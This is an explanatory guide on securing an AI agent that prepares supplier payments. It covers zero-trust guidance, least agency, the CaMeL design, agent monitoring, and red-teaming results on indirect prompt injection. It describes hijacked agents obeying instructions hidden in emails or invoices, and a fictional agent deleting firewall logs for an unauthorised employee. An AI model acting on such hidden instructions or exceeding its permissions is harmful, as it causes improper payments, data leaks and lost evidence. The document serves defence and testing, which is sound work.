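| Added by the company: an unpaid invoice matches a purchase order | | **Stopped** | Passes | **Stopped** |

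The ordinary zero-trust checks stop only the thief. A thief who took over the agent's computer would also pass the device check, and the agent's payment limits and any alarm about unusual activity might then be the only remaining safeguards.

Comparing requests with invoices and orders stops two more. This is an old accounting control, unrelated to networks, but a company can add it to the conditions the policy engine checks. The disputed bill still passes, because the supplier is real, the order exists and nobody has paid the invoice. If a colleague had recorded the dispute in the accounting system, another rule could have caught the bill. Otherwise, stopping it depends on the manager remembering the dispute when the request appears on the phone.

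Zero trust helps more when a request goes beyond the agent's permissions. If the email had told the agent to change the supplier's bank details, or if the agent had looked for a lost order in the salary folder, the policy engine would have refused the request. According to Rose and colleagues, a good design should keep a compromised account from reaching anything outside its normal work. They also acknowledge that someone with valid credentials may still use whatever the account can open. Thieves who want money, they add, may value an account with access to payments as highly as an administrator's, so the clerk's agent would be one of their first targets.

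### What NIST anticipated in 2020

SP 800-207 warns in a short passage that an attacker may "induce or coerce" a non-person entity (any actor on the network that isn't human) to do something the attacker has no right to do. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the passage specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

But the passage covers only software that helps run the zero-trust system, for example by adjusting policy in place of a human administrator. Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might get such a program to grant wider access, or steal its credentials and impersonate it. They noted that software can often log in with less proof of identity than a person needs, such as a single key instead of two proofs. How these programs should authenticate was still an open question.

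NIST didn't discuss a program that does office work behind the gateway, though elsewhere it counts programs among the users that policy must cover. It also didn't propose a specific remedy for manipulation. The remedy it offers, regular retuning, is for a different risk, in which the software mistakes harmless activity for an attack or the reverse. So in 2020 NIST had seen the agent problem coming but had not solved it.

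The passage suggests that no office agent at the clerk's company should be able to change the policy that restrains it, because an agent with that power could turn a refusal into permission. The agent shouldn't be able to read the full policy either, because, as Rose and colleagues point out, an attacker could learn from it which accounts are most worth stealing.

### Three sets of guidance from 2026

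OpenAI tells security chiefs that zero trust should be familiar to them, though developers are extending it for agents. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues instead that the principles require something entirely different of an AI system than of a person at a laptop. Guidance published in 2026 takes a middle position, keeping the principles and adding limits on what agents may do.

Anthropic's guide grades security measures in three tiers, but sources differ on their names. Anthropic's announcement of the guide, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) quotes a sentence from the guide that ranks them, from lowest to highest, as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* gives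 the same names as Pomerium. The quoted sentence is better evidence of the guide's wording than the announcement is. Anyone told that a product meets the "Advanced" tier should ask which list the seller means, since Advanced is the middle tier in one and the top tier in the other.

Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes the tiers in some detail:

| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
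|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Small teams and early deployments | Most organisations | Regulated industries and national security |
| Agent's identity | An identity that the agent proves cryptographically, with short-lived tokens | Certificates that both sides of a connection present | Keys held in special hardware |
| Permissions | Fixed by role, with everything else refused | Extra permissions that end after the task | A new decision at every action |
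| Isolation | Each service accepts only named callers | A separate restricted environment for each agent | Hardware protection for data in use |

Even the lowest tier rules out permanent keys and shared service passwords, which many companies still use. The guide treats dividing the network as a backup measure. The main protection is that each service accepts connections only from the callers its policy names, as the purchase-order archive should have done.

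Only the top tier includes a new decision for every action, and Pomerium calls that tier "aspirational" for most organisations, although NIST's definition of zero trust refers to decisions for each request. A company could reach the tier that Anthropic considers right for most organisations and still check its agent only once per session. That is probably too little for an agent that makes payments, but the company can require a new decision for each payment without building everything else in the top tier.

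According to Pomerium, the guide recommends automating the paperwork for incidents and leaving containment decisions to people, but Pomerium's summary table lists automatic containment in the Enterprise tier. A person may decide too slowly to stop an agent in time. The company could have software pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it, since a needless pause does little harm.

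Anthropic warns in its announcement that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions, as happened with the disputed bill.

**The US National Security Agency (NSA)** wrote its zero trust guidelines for the US military. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) counts 152 activities in the military's plan, 91 for a "target" level and 61 for an "advanced" one. The guidelines divide the 91 target-level activities into a discovery phase with 14, Phase One with 36 and Phase Two with 41, according to the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026). In the discovery phase, an organisation lists its data, applications, users and programs. It builds a secure foundation in Phase One and begins to connect the separate parts in Phase Two.

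The NSA (2026) released Phases One and Two on January 30. Guidelines for the advanced level "may be developed at a later date", and the NSA (2026) was still promising future phases when it opened a website for the series in May. The military's deadline for zero trust is 2027, according to ExecutiveGov.

These documents are useful as a work plan, especially because they start with an inventory, but they are less useful on agents. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) calls for continuous authentication and authorisation of every person and "non-person entity", a category that would group the clerk's agent with ordinary devices. A company that followed the plan would know which agent was asking for access, but it would have to decide for itself how to handle an agent that asks for the wrong thing.

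**The joint guidance** by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, including the NSA, is the most cautious of the three. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency and one of the six, announced it on May 1. In it, zero trust is one of several frameworks an organisation can build on before it installs an agent. The guidance also recommends controls that most companies don't have, including a central policy decision for each request and new cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged action.

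One of its fictional cases shows why a stored decision is dangerous. An organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access when it starts up, and the software stores that decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling component made by another company. The agent keeps using the stored permission for account changes that should each have required a new check. Because the organisation hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

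The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. By that advice, the clerk's company shouldn't let an agent handle its payments. But in the same document, they explain how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions: several agents must agree, and then a person confirms. They seem to expect many organisations to ignore the stricter advice. For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest approval by several agents, which is weak protection if the agents all read the same invoice.

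If the agent only fills in the fixed form and ordinary software makes the payments, the company follows most of the stricter advice, although the invoices are still confidential. The agencies recommend considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks that aren't worth doing.

### Least agency

Least privilege limits what an account can open, and least agency also limits how an agent may use that access. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay on Anthropic's guide, credits the idea to OWASP, which publishes software security advice. The essay describes least agency as limiting what an agent can do once it has access and setting how closely a person watches it. ForkLog's *Anthropic Advocates Zero Trust Approach for AI Agent Security* reports that Anthropic's version also covers how often the agent may act and which areas it can reach.

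Some writers use "zero trust" more loosely. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* reduces it to granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task", which is hard to distinguish from least privilege. The longer definition is more useful because it specifies what else the company should restrict.

Under least privilege, the clerk's agent has permission to prepare payments and no permission to open the salary folder. Least agency would add restrictions such as these:

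- The agent's payment tool accepts an invoice number and nothing else. Ordinary software looks up the payee and the amount.
- The tool refuses invoices that the company has already paid.
- The agent can prepare no more than 40 payments a day.
- It can't start other agents or give them its work.
- A person checks every payment to a new supplier.

With that tool, the agent couldn't have renewed the subscription, because there was no invoice for it, and it couldn't have paid invoice 118 twice. The policy engine no longer has to tell bad payments from good ones, since the agent can't request most of the bad ones. The agent could still pay the disputed bill, which has a valid invoice number.

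The joint guidance describes another fictional case where this would help. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install security updates on every computer. A dishonest employee asks it to install the update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the employee isn't in the privileged IT group. The deleted logs might have been evidence. If the agent's only tool had been one that installs approved updates, it couldn't have deleted the logs. Checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's would also have stopped the deletion.

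Narrow tools make an agent less useful. The clerk sometimes pays a deposit before an invoice arrives, which an agent limited to invoice numbers can't do. Somebody will want to add a general payment tool for such cases, but that would remove most of the protection. It is better to leave these exceptions to the clerk.

### What happens to the earlier assumptions

The next table assumes that the company has put its own services behind gateways, given the agent a separate identity and cut its permissions to what the job needs.

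| Assumption | Effect of zero trust | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who connects from inside the network may use the service | Removed | The gateway applies the same checks wherever the request comes from |
| Programs on one computer can trust each other | Reduced | Requests that never leave the computer may bypass the gateway, so local tools need their own login |
| A shared service will do only the job people set it up for | Reduced | Policy limits who can use it, but a permitted user may still get it to contact other sites |
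| Whoever presents a token is its owner | Reduced | A copied token fails on another computer, but works for a thief who controls the agent's computer |
| Unused permissions do no harm | Reduced | The company removes them, but the ones left include the power to pay |
| The person named in the log took the action | Removed | The log names the agent and the person separately |
| A request from a logged-in session is one the user wanted | Untouched | The checks show who sent the request and from where |
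| Text that the agent reads can't give it orders | Untouched | The policy engine never sees the text |
| Someone will notice an odd request | Reduced | Checks on past activity catch unusual times and amounts, but not an ordinary amount paid for a bad reason |
| People work at human speed | Reduced | Policy can limit how much the agent does, if somebody sets the limit |
| People stop when they are unsure | Untouched | A refusal blocks one request, and the agent may look for another route |
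| People fear the consequences | Untouched | Being checked gives the agent nothing to lose |
| Two approvals mean two separate judgements | Reduced | Policy can require two identities, but the same text may mislead two agents |

Zero trust removes only the assumptions that a system can check directly, such as which agent sent a request, so assumptions about somebody's intentions remain. Checking faster or more often doesn't remove them, because an agent that makes a bad payment has the right identity at every check.

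The two entries marked "removed" also depend on where the company has installed the controls. The bank's log, for example, may still show only the clerk's name.

### When a company has only part of it

Most companies will run a mixture of old and new systems. Rose and colleagues expect this to last for an "indefinite period", as organisations move one business process at a time. An agent may therefore pass a strict check at one service and find the next one open to anybody on the network.

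**Old systems** often can't work with a gateway of their own. A company can put one gateway in front of a group of them, but it may not protect each system separately. Rose and colleagues warn that users may be able to see resources they have no right to open. If the purchase-order archive shares a gateway with an old payroll database, an agent with permission to read orders may be able to reach the payroll too. The company should group old systems by who needs them, even if grouping them by where they run would be cheaper.

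**Shared accounts** hide who is making each request, which is the policy engine's most important input. If the whole finance team and the agent use one login at a supplier's website, the engine can't apply a rule to the agent alone. Records of past activity are also less useful, because two hundred extra requests from the agent may look like a busy month-end for the team.

**Coarse policy** is harder to notice because every component appears to work. If the only rule is that the agent may prepare payments, the policy engine can't distinguish an invoice from a subscription. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, argue that common login and authorisation standards, including OAuth, are too coarse and static for agents. Many companies do use OAuth that way, but the standard also allows a token for a single transaction. Often the company hasn't written down which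 payments belong to the job, and new technology won't fix that.

Rose and colleagues suggest running a new zero trust system in a reporting-only mode at first, in which it grants most requests and records what the policy would have refused. This makes sense for people, because a faulty policy could stop them from working. But an agent installed during this period would face almost no restraint, though the company might believe zero trust was protecting it. The records would also describe the clerk's habits, not the agent's. The company could run the agent on copies of old invoices during these weeks, so that the system learns what the agent's work looks like without putting money at risk.

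Once the policy is in force, the whole company depends on the policy engine. If the engine fails, nobody can pay a supplier, and staff will be tempted to bypass it. The company should decide beforehand who may bypass it and for how long, and should keep the agent switched off until the engine works again.

A tester can find most of these gaps with a few harmless requests:

- Try to reach each service from the agent's computer without going through the gateway. A service that answers isn't covered.
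- Repeat the revocation test, but remove only one permission. If the agent can still use it in the same session, the system is relying on an old decision.
- Have the agent request payment of a test invoice and then of a test subscription from the same supplier. If both go through, the policy is too coarse to separate the tasks.
- Ask for something the policy forbids and confirm that the gateway refuses it, since an entry in a log may mean only that the system is still in reporting mode.

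Rose and colleagues advise starting with a process where a fault would do little damage, such as a purchasing system that a few people use, rather than the email that everyone needs. The purchase-order archive fits that description. If its gateway wrongly refuses a request, somebody in finance waits for an order, and the company can correct the policy before it puts the payment service behind a gateway too.

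## Limit and test what an authorised agent can still do

Once the payment service is also behind a gateway, the company can tell which agent requested each payment and for whom. But the agent can still pay the disputed bill because it has a valid identity, permission to prepare payments, and a real invoice from a real supplier.

*How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood. But Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would not have allowed a year earlier. A company that buys its model from someone else has little influence over how often the model fails, so it has to focus mainly on limiting the damage.

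### Is strict zero trust enough?

In *The Agent Identity Problem*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Valenzuela argues that zero trust applies directly to agents if a company checks every action, not only the connection. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each action with a list the company wrote when it installed the agent. If the agent's job is to read documents and draft replies, the gateway blocks an attempt to send passwords to an outside address, whatever text prompted it.

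Nik Kale disagrees in an SC Media commentary, arguing that checks on identity and permission can't show that anybody asked for the action. Valenzuela concedes much of this, noting that a hijacked agent can have a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal network address.

The invoice example shows where they really disagree. Suppose the company applies zero trust as strictly as it can and gives the agent a separate grant for each payment. Each grant names the invoice, supplier and amount, and works only once.

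| Request | With a grant for any payment to an approved supplier | With a grant for one named invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the document-signing subscription | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay invoice 118 a second time | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay the disputed bill | Allowed | Depends on who issues the grant |

If the agent requests its own grants after reading the mailbox, an email can influence what it requests, and the gateway merely confirms the agent's choice. If ordinary software instead issues a grant for every invoice that matches a purchase order, the disputed bill gets one too. Only a person who knows about the dispute, or a rule that checks a record of it, would hold the grant back.

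Kale's remedy has the same difficulty. The software around the model would combine the user's request with the operation it calls for, compute a short fingerprint of both and sign it. Before acting, a tool would check that this record is present and validly signed, and that the declared operation matches the one the tool has been asked to perform. This works well if the user asks for a summary and a hidden instruction leads the agent to change a customer's email address. But "process this month's invoices" covers dozens of payments that the clerk hasn't listed. The declared operation would be "prepare a payment", so paying the disputed bill would match it too.

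Part of the disagreement is about what counts as zero trust. If the term includes comparing payments with orders and recorded disputes, zero trust can stop every request in the table. But the protection then comes from accounting rules that somebody at the company has to write, and checks on identity and permission only make those rules enforceable.

### Control what leaves and what lasts

An agent that has read the salary budgets does less harm if it can't send them anywhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a setting that lets an agent send email only to addresses at a chosen domain. Such settings limit what the agent can ask an application to do, but they don't filter what the application returns. For example, a company could stop an agent from searching its mail for the word "confidential", but a permitted search might still return an email containing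 that word. The company therefore has to set separate limits on what the agent can read.

Each supplier has its own domain, so permitting only one wouldn't suit the clerk's job. The agent could instead choose a supplier and a standard message, and ordinary software could take the address from the supplier's record. Unusual questions would go to a person.

OpenAI also recommends planning how to recover from each consequential action. The accounting system could keep old versions of supplier records so that staff can restore them. But recovery only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the bank allows cancellations for only four hours, the manager's Friday review will be too late to cancel a bad payment made on Monday.

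Retries need similar care because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, software can repeat an action when a confirmation is lost. The payment software could give each invoice a fixed reference and reject a second payment with the same reference.

Actions with large effects need approval from someone other than the agent. People become less attentive as requests pile up, so the company should decide which effects most deserve their attention. Each approval must also cover only what the person saw. Zhou and Zhang note that an action can still be waiting in a queue when its approval is no longer valid. For example, a manager might confirm a payment in the morning, and a colleague might correct the supplier's bank account at noon. The software should check the payee, account and amount again just before the money leaves, and ask the manager again if anything has changed.

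### Keep a stranger's text from choosing the action

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the clerk's invoices, it could work like this:

1. The main model receives the clerk's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts their details, looks up the orders and prepares the payments.
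2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs something from an email, a second model reads the email and returns values such as an invoice number and an amount. This second model has no tools.
3. The software keeps track of where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each action, it checks this information against a policy. The company could require, for example, that every bank account number come from the supplier's record.

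An email that tells the agent to change a supplier's account can't add that step to the program, because the main model wrote the program without seeing the email.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as an office and a bank, with attacks hidden in some of the material. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Rewording an attack doesn't defeat the separation, because CaMeL doesn't need a model to recognise attacks, though it does depend on correct policies.

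As with the fixed form, a stranger can still supply a wrong amount, so the software has to compare it with the order. The program also pays the disputed bill, because it is one of this month's invoices. The design doesn't suit a request such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", because the main model can't plan the task without knowing what the email says.

The company gets much of the same benefit when one agent fills in a fixed form and ordinary software makes the payment. CaMeL is more useful for varied work, where nobody can write the program in advance.

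### Withdraw authority along a chain of agents

When one agent passes work to another, the second may still hold valid credentials after the first is compromised. Suppose the clerk's invoice agent asks a translation agent to look up an order in the archive. If a stranger then takes control of the invoice agent through an email, the translation agent's token is still genuine, so nothing about it would cause the archive to refuse it.

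Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, a paper from November, separate the authority an agent has received from the authority it can use at a particular moment. In simplified form, their rule is:

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

E(t), the authority the agent can use at time t, is the overlap of D, C(t) and K(t). D is everything the agent received through its chain of grants. C(t) is what the policy allows on this branch of the work at time t, and K(t) is what the policy allows given the known condition of the agent and those above it in the chain.

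In their example, an agent has received permission to read and write, so D = {read, write}. A monitor then reports a problem with an agent higher in the chain. Under the policy, this blocks writing but not reading, so K(t) and E(t) both shrink to {read} without anyone cancelling a credential. If the problem turns out to be a false alarm, the permission to write can return, but the agent can never gain more than D.

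Warnings also travel in the other direction. If the translation agent finds a hidden instruction in a foreign invoice, the policy engine can stop the invoice agent from preparing that payment while letting it prepare the others. The policy can put the affected branch in a restricted mode or in "jail", where it can perform only a short list of harmless operations or none. The company needs a separate barrier to isolate the running program as well.

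When required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the default is to refuse the request. That is sensible for payments, but a broken monitor could then stop the company from paying anyone.

Khan and Syed present a model with worked examples but no measurements. The model relies on other software to detect that an agent has a problem, which is a large gap because a hijacked agent may look normal. It also can't reverse an action that finished before the warning arrived or control a service that an agent can reach without going through the gateway.

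Ending one person's grant should work differently from responding to a compromised agent. In Zhou and Zhang's VERA system, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant still supports it. So if the clerk leaves the company, the translation agent should keep working for a colleague who has granted it access separately. If somebody has taken over the agent, it should stop working for both the clerk and the colleague.

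### What attackers achieved in tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of how easily hidden text can hijack an agent. CAISI ran the tests on AgentDojo with Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent received an ordinary task, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task as well.

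The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each, because a model may respond differently to the same text. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, so the average is a poor guide to likely damage. Far better models have replaced the one CAISI tested, but a company can still make the mistake of testing its agent once, with old attacks, and trusting the score.

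*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later public competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 41 scenarios, agents used office and shopping tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

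Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The attackers did have unusual advantages, since they could read the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the reported rates are averages across beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could do better. Even a low success rate matters, because anyone can email the finance department repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

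The success rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models and achieved more than 60,000 policy violations, again about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. A company that hears an attack success rate from a seller should ask whether it covers every attempt or only the best ones.

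Attackers could adapt in these tests, but the published results compare models or attacks, not the same agent with and without an added control. They also omit how much ordinary work the agents completed.

### Watching what the agent does

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) compare controls for agents on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. They present their system, AEGIS, as extending zero trust from an agent's identity to its behaviour.

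In AEGIS, the operator first lists which files, network addresses and programs a task may use and how much data it may send out. A monitor in the operating system tracks what the agent does and sends a signed record every second to a central program, which compares it with the list. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

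The researchers tried four kinds of attack. In three, harmful instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder shared by different users' jobs, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. The researchers ran each attack three times on a working machine, and AEGIS detected it every time, typically within about half a second.

They also replayed the same attacks against simpler defences:

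| Defence | Attacks detected, out of four |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 |
| Filter for sensitive data leaving the network | 2 |
| Audit of file access | 2 |
| Strict isolation of the agent | 2 |
| Analysis of each agent's behaviour separately | 0 |

AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but with so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers do not report a task completion rate.

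Detection came after data had begun to leave. On the working machine, the median amount that escaped ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is a trivial part of a scientific dataset, but it is enough to hold a bank account number. Half a second may also be too late for the clerk's company, because one completed payment can be the whole loss, so some control has to stop the payment before it happens.

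The researchers chose both the attacks and the checks. Each time they switched off one specialised check, exactly one attack got through. A version that checked only file locations caught none. So each check contributes something, but a fifth kind of attack might not trigger any of them. The researchers don't report a test against an attacker who knew the rules and tried to stay within them.

The disputed bill would raise no alarm here either, because the agent would open a permitted file, contact the permitted bank and send a normal amount of data. Li, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as strong as the list of permitted behaviour.

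Valenzuela also recommends detecting trouble by planting decoy credentials that no task requires. The company could leave a fake payroll password in a folder and raise an alert if the agent tries to use it. Valenzuela calls any contact with a decoy an unambiguous sign of a compromise or an agent exceeding its scope. The agent might also find the decoy while searching for a lost order, but the company would still want to know that the search had gone that far.

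None of these experiments isolates the effect of zero trust in a working organisation. Dantuluri and Sundi, for example, tested their broker with scripted agents in an invented environment. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar departments using the same agent, some with a check on every request and some without, and count both losses and completed work.

### An acceptance check for the payment agent

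Before the agent handles real money, the company should list the outcomes it can't accept and try to produce each one on a copy of its systems. For most of these tests, a person should submit the bad request directly, using the agent's test credentials. If the tester only plants an instruction in an invoice and the model ignores it, the test doesn't show whether the payment software would have refused the request. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend examining which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did.

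| Outcome to block | What the tester does | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to an unverified account | Requests a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier's record | The payment software refuses, and the test bank shows no transfer |
| The company pays twice | Submits a paid invoice again after a simulated connection fault | The test bank shows one transfer |
| The agent makes a new commitment | Requests payment for a subscription with no order | The request goes to a named person, and no money moves |
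| The company pays a disputed bill | Records a dispute, then requests payment | The software refuses until a person clears the dispute |
| A payment changes after approval | Alters the amount after the manager confirms it | The software asks the manager again |
| Confidential data leaves | Tries to send a marked test document to an outside address | The outside mailbox receives nothing |
| Work continues after a stop | Suspends the invoice agent halfway through a batch | No unfinished work from that agent leads to a payment, even if another agent already has it |

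The evidence should come from the system where the harm would occur, such as the test bank or the outside mailbox. OpenAI advises keeping enough evidence to distinguish a blocked attempt from one that took effect. The log should also record which control blocked the attempt. If a payment failed only because the test bank was offline, the company still doesn't know whether its own control works.

A second round of tests should run the live agent on copies of old invoices, with harmless test instructions hidden in some of them. The company should repeat each case and include attacks written for this agent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test set made up only of attacks that have worked on weak models may therefore make the agent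 look safer than it is.

Good results in this round are weaker evidence than a refusal by the payment software, because an agent that resists all 60 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 5%. The company should therefore not accept an agent if its resistance to hidden instructions is the only thing preventing one of the outcomes in the table.

The second round should also measure useful work, since an agent that refuses every invoice would be safe but useless. Before the test, the finance department could decide what share of ordinary invoices the agent must complete correctly without help. If the controls push the agent below that share, staff will be tempted to switch the controls off. The company could then give the agent a smaller job, such as filling in the forms.

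The person accountable for the agent should sign off the test results and have the authority to refuse. OpenAI recommends another review when an agent gains new tools, access to more data, more autonomy or a different place to run. The company should also retest the payment agent after any incident and after a change to the purchase-order process, because several of the controls depend on that process. It should retest when the model changes too, since a new model might find a way around a control that the current agent has never bypassed.

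Attacks change too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers of the public competition had repeated it several times by August 2026. The company could rerun its tests with new attacks every three months, even if it has changed nothing. If a test fails, a person should take over the payments until somebody has fixed and retested the control. At least one employee therefore needs to keep a working login and remember how to do the job.
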